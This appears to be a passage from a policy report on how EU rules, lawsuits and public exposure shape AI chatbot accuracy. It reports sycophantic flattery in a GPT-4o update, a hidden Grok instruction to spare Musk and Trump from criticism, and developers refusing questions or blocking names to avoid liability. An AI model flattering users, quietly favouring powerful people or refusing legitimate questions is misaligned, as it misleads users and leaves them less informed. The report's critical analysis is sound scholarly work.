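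On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026), it was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has four months to comply, until January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

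It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves pages, not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. On the narrower reading, a false answer about a vaccine would fall under the rules only if ChatGPT had searched the web first. That would be a poor result, because answers given without a search are usually harder to check.

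A false answer also has to contribute to a risk that the DSA lists, such as harm to elections, public health, minors or fundamental rights, which include media pluralism. Giving voters the wrong polling date would count, unlike inventing the meaning of an abbreviation. The Commission treated hallucination as a possible risk of this kind in May 2024, when it ordered Microsoft to provide documents about Bing's AI features, partly because of false answers that could mislead voters.

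For AI systems that are very large search engines, or part of one, the Omnibus makes the DSA's assessments and audits the regulators' starting point for checking compliance with both the DSA and the AI Act.

Outsiders may wait a long time to read these assessments, because a company can withhold them until its audit is complete. The first platforms under the DSA assessed their risks in August 2023 and published the results in November 2024. On that schedule, OpenAI's first assessment would appear around April 2028, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

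Researchers can act sooner, because once the duties apply, approved researchers can ask OpenAI for data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could usefully ask OpenAI for a random sample of ChatGPT's answers about elections and health in several European languages, with the links shown and a record of whether ChatGPT searched the web. They could then measure how many answers were wrong, how many links supported the answers and how many questions ChatGPT refused.

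### The proceedings against X over Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform, as the DSA requires.

None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The investigation was still open on December 3, 2026.

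The case is about illegal images, but its result will affect the treatment of false statements, which Grok also produced in several well-known incidents in 2025. If X is allowed to leave a built-in chatbot out of its risk reports, other platforms could do the same, and auditors would have no assessment of the chatbot to check. Agence Europe quotes a Commission source as saying that ChatGPT is like a search engine, but that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

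In an earlier case that has gone further, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue checkmarks used deceptive design that could expose users to scams and manipulation. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that X is still asking a court to annul the 2025 decision, with support from the US government.

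### False statements about real people

The GDPR's accuracy rule applies to chatbots, but only for personal data. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate information about people. The rule covers harmless mistakes as well as damaging ones, so a person can use it without proving defamation, which claimants in German courts have had to do.

The privacy group noyb has used the rule against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong instead of indicating that it lacked the information. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said correction was not possible, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024).

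OpenAI's answer reflects how language models work. A model has no editable field for a person's birthday, as a database does, because its information is spread over billions of numbers that also affect other answers. The developer can block answers about a name, but this also removes true information. It could also train the model to admit ignorance about people it has little information on, which would meet much of noyb's complaint.

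In the second, far more serious case, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that it replied he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to penalize OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune its model to prevent similar errors, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

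ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story by then because OpenAI had added web search, which let it look people up, so the complaint cannot have caused that improvement. As noyb pointed out, the false information might also remain in the model and reappear when ChatGPT does not search.

It is unclear whether the Austrian or Norwegian complaint has led to a decision. A similar Polish complaint from August 2023 was still under investigation when CPO Magazine covered the Austrian one.

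Italy's regulator acted faster, stopping OpenAI from processing Italians' data in March 2023. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. To get the ban lifted, OpenAI had to let people request correction of false information about them, or erasure if correction was not technically possible. It introduced a way to request erasure and said it could not yet make corrections. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but a Rome court annulled that decision on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

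### Which changes the rules required

| Change | Reason | Evidence that the rule caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lets people ask it to erase false information about them | Order from Italy's data protection authority | Documented |
| OpenAI publishes the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT search | DSA duty | Documented |
| X proposes remedies for the breaches behind its fine | DSA decision | Documented, but this concerns a social network, not an AI model |
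| Google tests and reports on harmful manipulation | Possibly the Code of Practice | Not shown |
| ChatGPT stops calling Holmen a murderer | Web search, added before the complaint | Not shown |

The documented changes let outsiders see or ask for something, but none has made a chatbot's answers more accurate in general. The user count mattered more than it appears to, because the Commission needed that figure to designate ChatGPT.

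ChatGPT's designation offers a better test. Researchers could measure the accuracy and sourcing of ChatGPT's answers about elections and health before January 2027 and again a year later, and do the same for chatbots that the Commission has not designated. If ChatGPT improved much more than the others, that would support the link to the DSA.

### Objections and replies

Many companies say that the rules cost too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. EU legislators conceded part of this when they wrote that the burden had been heavier than expected. But the objection is strongest for makers of high-risk products, many of which are small companies. The largest chatbot developers already test their models extensively, so documenting the results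 should add little to their costs.

The rules can also delay products. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after launching it in the United States, and blamed Europe's complex regulation. People lose something during such a delay only if the product would have left them better informed than the tools they already had, and nobody seems to have measured whether it would. A delay may be worthwhile if the developer spends it fixing errors, but probably not if the time goes to paperwork.

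Critics also complain that the rules produce disclosure instead of accuracy. They are largely right about Article 50 and documents that only regulators see, but less convincing about the DSA, because researchers can use the data to find faults and the Commission can order a company to reduce the risks. The AI Office could get more from the documentation by asking each developer for results on the same outside factuality test and publishing them where the law allows.

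The hardest objection is that the DSA could discourage lawful speech. It does not make false statements illegal, and it requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they assess and reduce risks. But a company that fears a fine of 6% of its revenue may make its chatbot avoid contested subjects altogether. Officials could also press the company to favor their own view of what harms "civic discourse". US officials are already urging the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly, and Vergnolle doubts the EU will manage to act on disinformation if it cannot act on child abuse images.

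Auditors can check for excessive caution by asking a chatbot factual questions about contested subjects, such as what a party's manifesto contains or how many people a country admitted last year. If the chatbot refuses more of them than it did before the rules applied, its developer has reduced its legal risk by leaving users less informed. OpenAI could report this refusal rate next to the error rate in its risk assessment, so that the Commission does not favor a chatbot for avoiding errors by refusing to answer.

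## Using legal liability for false chatbot statements

The European rules mostly concern how a company manages risk in general, whereas a lawsuit usually starts with a particular false statement that harmed someone. That person can ask a court for money or for an order that the company stop repeating the statement. There are three main routes for such a lawsuit.

| Route | Who brings the claim | What they must prove |
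|---|---|---|
| Defamation (US version) | The person or business named | Someone else received a false statement of fact about them, the company was at fault, and the statement harmed their reputation |
| Negligent misstatement | Someone who relied on the answer | The company owed them a duty of care, carelessly misled them, and caused a loss because they reasonably relied on the answer |
| Consumer protection | Usually a public authority, sometimes a customer | The company misled people about its product |

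Most hallucinations fall outside all three. For example, an invented meaning for an abbreviation doesn't damage anyone's reputation, and a user who spots the error in time loses nothing.

### Fault, warnings and immunity

The two sides in AI defamation cases rarely argue about whether the statement was false and instead argue about three other issues, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

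The first issue is fault. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person generally has to prove only negligence. Both standards are harder to apply to chatbots than to human writers, because nobody at the developer reads most answers before users do. Claimants therefore argue that a company is at fault once it has ignored a complaint. Courts traditionally judge fault at the time of publication, but repeating a falsehood after a complaint is a new publication.

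Developers also argue that a reasonable reader would not take a chatbot's answer as fact, because they warn users about possible errors. This argument is harder to defend the weaker the warning is and the more the company promotes its product as a research tool.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that someone else provided. It clearly applies when a search engine lists another site's page, but it is unsettled whether it applies when the search engine's own model writes a summary.

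### What happened in the main cases

| Case | False statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A customer could claim a discount after travelling | Customer won in February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced embezzlement accusations | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the January 6 Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
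| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist faced sexual assault accusations and had a criminal record | Judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general had sued the company | Back in state court since January 2026, with no trial reported |
| Keene v. Google | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the case survived; amended complaint filed in October 2026 |

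In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts that Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the airline's website over another. The decision does not bind other courts. It was also against the business using the chatbot, so it puts pressure on AI developers only if such businesses demand better products.

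In *Walters*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, OpenAI won on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters could not show negligence or actual malice, and he admitted that he had suffered no harm. The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI, because ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the linked document, and the journalist had his own copy and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

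Robby Starbuck's case against Google is less favorable to the developer. His complaint lists 22 statements made between August and October 2025, after he had sent two letters to Google's legal department. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged who received the statements, actual malice or damages. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss any part of the case. Google did not raise Section 230, so the decision does not settle whether it applies. Starbuck uses older statements by Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, only as evidence that Google knew of the problem, although Claims Journal described the ruling as about Bard.

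The ruling is a modest victory because, at this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could conceivably succeed. Some of Starbuck's evidence also comes from the chatbot itself, which told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. Adams allowed these claims for now, but the chatbot could have invented them too. She also declined to consider Google's warnings until there is evidence of what users saw.

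Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim because it can identify specific losses. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, customers cancelled contracts worth $388,000 after reading about a nonexistent lawsuit in Google's AI output. The company says it lost nearly $25 million in sales in 2024 and is seeking at least $110 million. It is probably not a public figure, so it would only have to prove negligence.

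James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, has to prove actual malice in his defamation suit against Google. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegations that Google privately apologized for false statements and that its AI Overviews still contained false claims about him in September 2026.

Some disputes will never produce a public ruling. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle, and a court sent the case to private arbitration.

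### Why Google lost in Munich

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), banned Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies (case 26 O 869/26). Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". For that search, the AI Overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. It had confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

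German courts had treated search engines as intermediaries that need to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. The court gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews as Google's own statements:

- The overview answered the question in its own words, organized the material under its own headings and gave advice. Google alone controlled the system that did this.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
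- The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages for claims they had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody might be answerable for the rest.
- People need ordinary search to use the internet, but they can manage without AI Overviews. Google can also check a summary against its sources without contacting their authors.

Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the overview was a complete statement with no indication that it might be unreliable. German press law already holds publishers responsible for front-page statements that readers can understand without opening the paper. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The heading identified the text as an AI overview but did not warn that it might be inaccurate. A prominent warning beside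 the doubtful claim would be a different case, though the court's reasoning gives Google little reason to expect to win it.

The maximum fine of €250,000 applies to each breach of the court's order, not to each false summary. The publishers received no damages and lost two of their claims, one of them about a statement that neither overview contained. But they did not have to prove fault, the main obstacle in American cases. The court left open whether Google has to check a summary only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form.

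Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December.

The ruling is an interim injunction, and German procedure does not let such cases reach the Federal Court of Justice, so a different case may settle the question first. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. A Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for an AI Overview, but PPC Land reports that the court rejected the claim because the summary was not false.

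### Public enforcement

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years, it must either explain what its advertised accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

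A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 is hard to establish. To be 95% confident of it, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Authorities could ask for similar evidence when a large developer advertises its progress, as OpenAI did when it announced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims. This approach addresses general accuracy, which defamation cases rarely do, but a company can avoid it by publishing no figure.

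Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. The suits are mainly about safety, but they also allege dangerous medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a private suit that raises the medical issue more directly, in which a man alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

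### What errors cost a developer

A simple model shows when liability gives a developer a reason to act:

expected cost = damaging false statements × chance that each leads to a payout × average payout

Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year (about 160,000 a second) and an assumed error rate of 10%. Like the Miami Herald's hourly estimate, theirs applies a test's error rate to ordinary searches and counts every search as if it showed a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) found summaries on 18% of searches in March 2025. At that share, their estimate falls to about 2,900 a second. If summaries now appear on half of searches, it is about 7,900.

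Very few of these errors could lead to a lawsuit. At 2,900 a second, Google would make about 90 billion errors a year. If one in a million seriously damaged someone's reputation, there would be about 90,000 such cases. If one in 10,000 of those led to a payout averaging $500,000, the expected cost would be about $5 million a year, which is very little for Google. A few awards as large as Wolf River's demand would make the cost far higher.

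The next table compares three responses, using invented costs. The last two columns show the developer's net saving if it expects to pay out $5 million a year and if it expects to pay out $50 million.

| Response | Payouts avoided | Yearly cost | Net saving at $5 million | Net saving at $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve accuracy | 50% | $4 million | −$1.5 million | $21 million |
| Refuse questions about reputations | 90% | $1 million | $3.5 million | $44 million |
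| Switch off summaries | 100% | $200 million | −$195 million | −$150 million |

Higher damages make better accuracy worth paying for, but in this example refusing to answer these questions still saves more. Refusing also weakens the case for improving accuracy afterwards, because only $5 million of the $50 million in liability remains, and halving that would save $2.5 million but cost $4 million. Improving accuracy is the better choice only if it has other benefits, such as better answers on every subject, or if refusals drive enough users to a rival.

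The legal standard matters as well as the size of the award. In *Walters*, the court gave OpenAI credit for its work to reduce hallucinations. Such a negligence rule encourages developers to take reasonable precautions, but a company that already matches its competitors may gain little legal protection by doing more. Similarly, if a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is enough to avoid liability, developers have no legal reason to show which answers are doubtful. Courts could instead give weight only to specific warnings, such as ChatGPT's statement in *Walters* that it could not open the document. That would reward developers for building products that flag doubtful answers.

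### How developers responded

As a result of Starbuck's lawsuit, which Meta settled in August 2025, the company took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Meta then said it had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy since they began working together, but it published no measurements with that statement, so the improvement is unproven. The settlement also gave one side of a political dispute a say in how a widely used model handles politics, which could just as easily make its answers less accurate as more accurate.

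Google said it acted quickly to fix the false statement about Wolf River as soon as it learned of the problem. But in November 2025, results for a search about complaints against Wolf River again mentioned the nonexistent lawsuit.

The Munich publishers got a better correction before the court ruled, when Google's summaries began to include a statement that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious company. Google told the court that a machine-learning revision had removed the old text, so it is unclear whether anyone acted on the complaint. The court's later order gives Google a documented duty not to repeat the banned claims, but it did not cause this correction.

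In some cases, OpenAI appears to have responded to ChatGPT's false statements about people by blocking their names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to produce certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that one was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery that he had helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged a third name, David Mayer, by mistake.

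Some evidence supports a link between complaints and these filters. ChatGPT stopped producing Hood's name after he threatened to sue, but it went on producing the names of most people who had not complained. The filter on Hood's name also prevents ChatGPT from saying that he was a whistleblower, and it affects everyone else called Brian Hood.

### Getting accuracy instead of silence

Schneier and Sanders welcome strict liability for AI answers. They argue that a company would be liable if its human writers made the same mistakes, and that it should not escape liability by replacing them with software. They accept that this may make some AI products unprofitable. The argument is persuasive for a claim like Wolf River's, where the company profits from the summaries and someone else bears the loss from an error.

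Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will instead stop naming businesses that they could confuse with others. This would protect those businesses from false accusations but make them harder to find. It could also hide important true information, such as a record of fraud. The name filters show that this risk is real, but the later summaries in Munich show that a developer can sometimes correct a confusion without refusing to answer. No case has yet been shown to make a frontier model more accurate in general.

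A claimant is more likely to get a useful correction by sending the company dated copies of the question, the false answer and any on-screen warnings, along with evidence of the truth. Starbuck's case shows that it also helps to find people who saw the statement, because a chatbot's estimate of its audience is poor evidence. In a settlement, the claimant could ask for an independent test instead of an advisory role.

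That test should cover people who have not complained, including some who share a name with someone notorious. It should also count correct, wrong and declined answers separately, so that a chatbot cannot pass just by declining to answer.

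## Exposing AI errors in public

Public ridicule of an AI error sometimes makes a developer change a product within hours, whereas a lawsuit over a false statement can take years. Exposure works when people the developer depends on see the error. Users may leave, investors may sell their shares, or politicians may threaten new rules, so the developer acts to limit the damage.

A single AI failure goes viral because it is funny or alarming. It takes almost no effort to publish, but it doesn't show how often the product goes wrong. A repeated public audit, such as the EBU and BBC's tests of AI assistants, measures an error rate and can show whether it changes. Critics can also point out what a developer left out, as they did with Google's missing hallucination figures.

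Even a very expensive failure may change little. In February 2023, Google's advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a false claim that the James Webb telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters reported the error two days later, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The error can't explain the whole fall, because Microsoft had just shown off its own AI search engine and Google's presentation that day disappointed investors. Google said the mistake showed the need for rigorous testing and pointed to its program of outside testers, but it had announced that program along with Bard, before anyone noticed the error.

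### How developers responded to viral failures

| Failure | Time to respond | Immediate change | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse, February 2024 | About two days | Google paused images of people | They returned in August 2024 with a new image model |
| Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza, May 2024 | About a week | Google restricted some sources and showed fewer summaries | The glue advice reappeared in June |
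| Apple's summaries of news alerts contained false headlines, December 2024 | 34 days | Apple suspended news summaries | They returned in 2025 as an option with a warning |
| Grok had an instruction to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, February 2025 | At once, according to xAI | xAI removed the instruction | Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer |
| ChatGPT became much more flattering, April 2025 | Two to three days | OpenAI changed its instructions, then withdrew the update | OpenAI added tests and changed its training |
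| Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated answers, May 2025 | Hours | xAI restored the old instructions and promised to publish them | Grok failed again in July |
| Grok posted antisemitic remarks, July 2025 | Less than a day | xAI took Grok offline and removed some instructions | xAI changed the instructions again within days |
| Google's Gemma invented criminal allegations against a senator, October 2025 | Hours | Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio website | Developers could still use it |
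| AI Overviews gave misleading ranges for liver tests, January 2026 | Nine days at most | Google removed the summaries for two searches | Reworded searches could still produce them |
| Bing's summaries repeated foreign propaganda, July 2026 | Under seven weeks | Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed searches | – |

In most of these cases, the developer withdrew a feature or narrowed what it covered. That protects users from the known error but doesn't make the product better at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

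The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit. Google said it had made more than a dozen improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and of user posts that could mislead. Within two weeks, reporters found that Google would again recommend an eighth of a cup of glue when asked how much to add, now citing news coverage of the original mistake. The limits on user posts also seem to have been narrow, since Facebook and Reddit were still among the most cited sources in Oumi's later test.

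Apple first responded to the BBC's complaint by promising to label the summaries more clearly. It suspended them only after more false headlines appeared.

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio shows how political pressure can work. Gemma, a family of models that developers can download, had falsely said that Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, and had produced links to fake news articles. Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* quotes a report that Blackburn published her letter to Google hours before the removal. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), Google said that it had not meant Gemma for consumers' factual questions, but kept it available to developers through its API.

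Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied and wrote a follow-up letter, quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from her office. She pointed out that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and could keep using it. She also noted that Gemini did not invent allegations when asked the same question, and argued that Google could therefore have prevented the error. One correct answer is weak evidence of that, but asking a company's small and large models the same questions could be a useful test.

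Google responded even more narrowly to the health errors. The Guardian found AI Overviews that gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Another listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which a cancer charity called "completely wrong information", according to Search Engine Journal. The OECD's incident record, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), is dated January 2, and by January 11 Google had removed the summaries for two searches about liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary.

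Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the criticized information accurate and supported by good websites. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a range that is accurate for one group of patients can falsely reassure someone in another.

### What OpenAI changed after the flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually informative account of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that the company withdrew. Its tests before release had generally looked good, and a small group of trial users had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the trial users and launched the update.

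OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. Late on Sunday, the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to make it flatter users less. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The account also covers hallucination and deception. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for both mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to treat both problems as possible reasons to block a launch, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

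At least part of the change lasted. In the GPT-5 system card, published that August, OpenAI mentioned the incident and said it had since scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI's promise about launches is harder to check, because the company does not seem to have named a launch that it blocked for hallucination or sycophancy.

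OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is the deepest change in any of these cases. The evidence supports a link to public exposure, since OpenAI acted as complaints spread, and rivals that faced no such ridicule withdrew nothing similar. But the link is not documented, because OpenAI had also been monitoring usage and private feedback and might have withdrawn the update anyway.

### What xAI's published instructions revealed

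xAI blamed each of Grok's failures on its instructions. In February, according to Fortune (2025), cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line about Musk and Trump without asking anyone. After the failure in May, xAI blamed another unauthorized change. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports.

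These safeguards did not prevent the July failure. xAI blamed outdated instructions that had led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In one very narrow repair, xAI told Grok not to search the web for its identity, because news of the incident had led it to give its surname as Hitler, as Willison (2025) shows from the published text.

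The publication of system prompts helped outsiders check xAI's explanations. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that a sentence xAI had blamed for the July failure was missing from the published prompt history, so that history was incomplete.

Instructions also reveal only part of what shapes a model. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns that a company with a careful long-term plan to sway opinion could use fine-tuning, which would be subtler and leave no trace in the instructions.

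xAI's decision to publish is a documented change in disclosure, because the company presented it as a response to the May failure. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still regularly releasing the text. The practice may have weakened since. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the instructions for its chatbots (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026)). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited xAI with publishing "some".

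### NewsGuard's repeated audits

NewsGuard began auditing leading chatbots in 2024, at first every month and now every quarter. Each audit uses ten false claims spreading online. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard records whether the chatbot debunked the claim, repeated it or gave no answer.

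| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise to web search. Chatbots that had once declined to discuss the news began answering, often drawing on unreliable sites.

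However, the chatbots also debunked a larger share of the claims, up from 51% to 65%. Whether they improved depends on how much worse it is to repeat a falsehood than to give no answer. With the one-point penalty from the factuality tests, the score fell only slightly, from 33 to 30, but with a three-point penalty it fell from −3 to −40.

The choice of month matters even more. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found a rise of only 2 percentage points in the share of repeated falsehoods. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) also shows the combined rate of repeated claims and non-answers falling from 40% in June to 25% in July. Each round uses only ten claims, so a few unusually hard ones can change the average a lot.

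Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 17%, according to Euronews. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so those rates represent three answers and five. Even if the prompts were independent, Claude's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

NewsGuard left the companies' names out of its public results for the first year, though in May 2025 it offered the named results to people who worked at AI companies. It first published scores by name that September (NewsGuard, 2025). The average in January 2026 was lower than in August 2025 but higher than in July, before the naming, so these averages don't show that naming companies affected developers. The announcement of the May 2026 round, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), does not include an overall score, and readers have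 to fill in a form to get the report. That reduces the public pressure a bad result can create.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells data on false claims to AI companies. Some conservatives accuse it of political bias in deciding which news sources are reliable.

Google and DuckDuckGo criticized the method of NewsGuard's joint test with NPR in July 2026. According to Huo, Google objected that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. The objection about rare questions is fair if someone uses the score to estimate errors in everyday use. The objection about context is weaker. In one answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not caution that it could not confirm the story until the sixth paragraph, and many readers would have stopped by then.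 Auditors could still report such mixed answers separately, so that developers get some credit for a warning.

The NPR test improved on the usual audit by also running the same questions through search engines. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a chatbot leaves people worse informed than the tool they would otherwise use.

### Errors that rarely become public

AI errors that go viral are easy to recognize. Almost anyone can see that glue does not belong on pizza, but it took medical knowledge to see what was wrong with the liver-test ranges. A slightly one-sided summary is even harder to expose, because each answer can look reasonable by itself.

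Private conversations are another obstacle to exposing AI errors. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

If most users already believe an error, it is unlikely to embarrass the developer, but a correct answer that contradicts them might. Users can also campaign to bring a fault back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old model's warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and made GPT-5 friendlier, though it reported that the change did not increase sycophancy.

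Political standing affects which errors have consequences. Google acted within hours of a senator's letter, but its search results repeated the false claim about Wolf River Electric long after Wolf River had complained. Trump's order on AI purchasing cited Gemini's historical images as an example 17 months after they appeared. By contrast, six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI, alongside similar ones with three rivals.

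### Making an exposure effective

A critic who wants more than a quick patch should:

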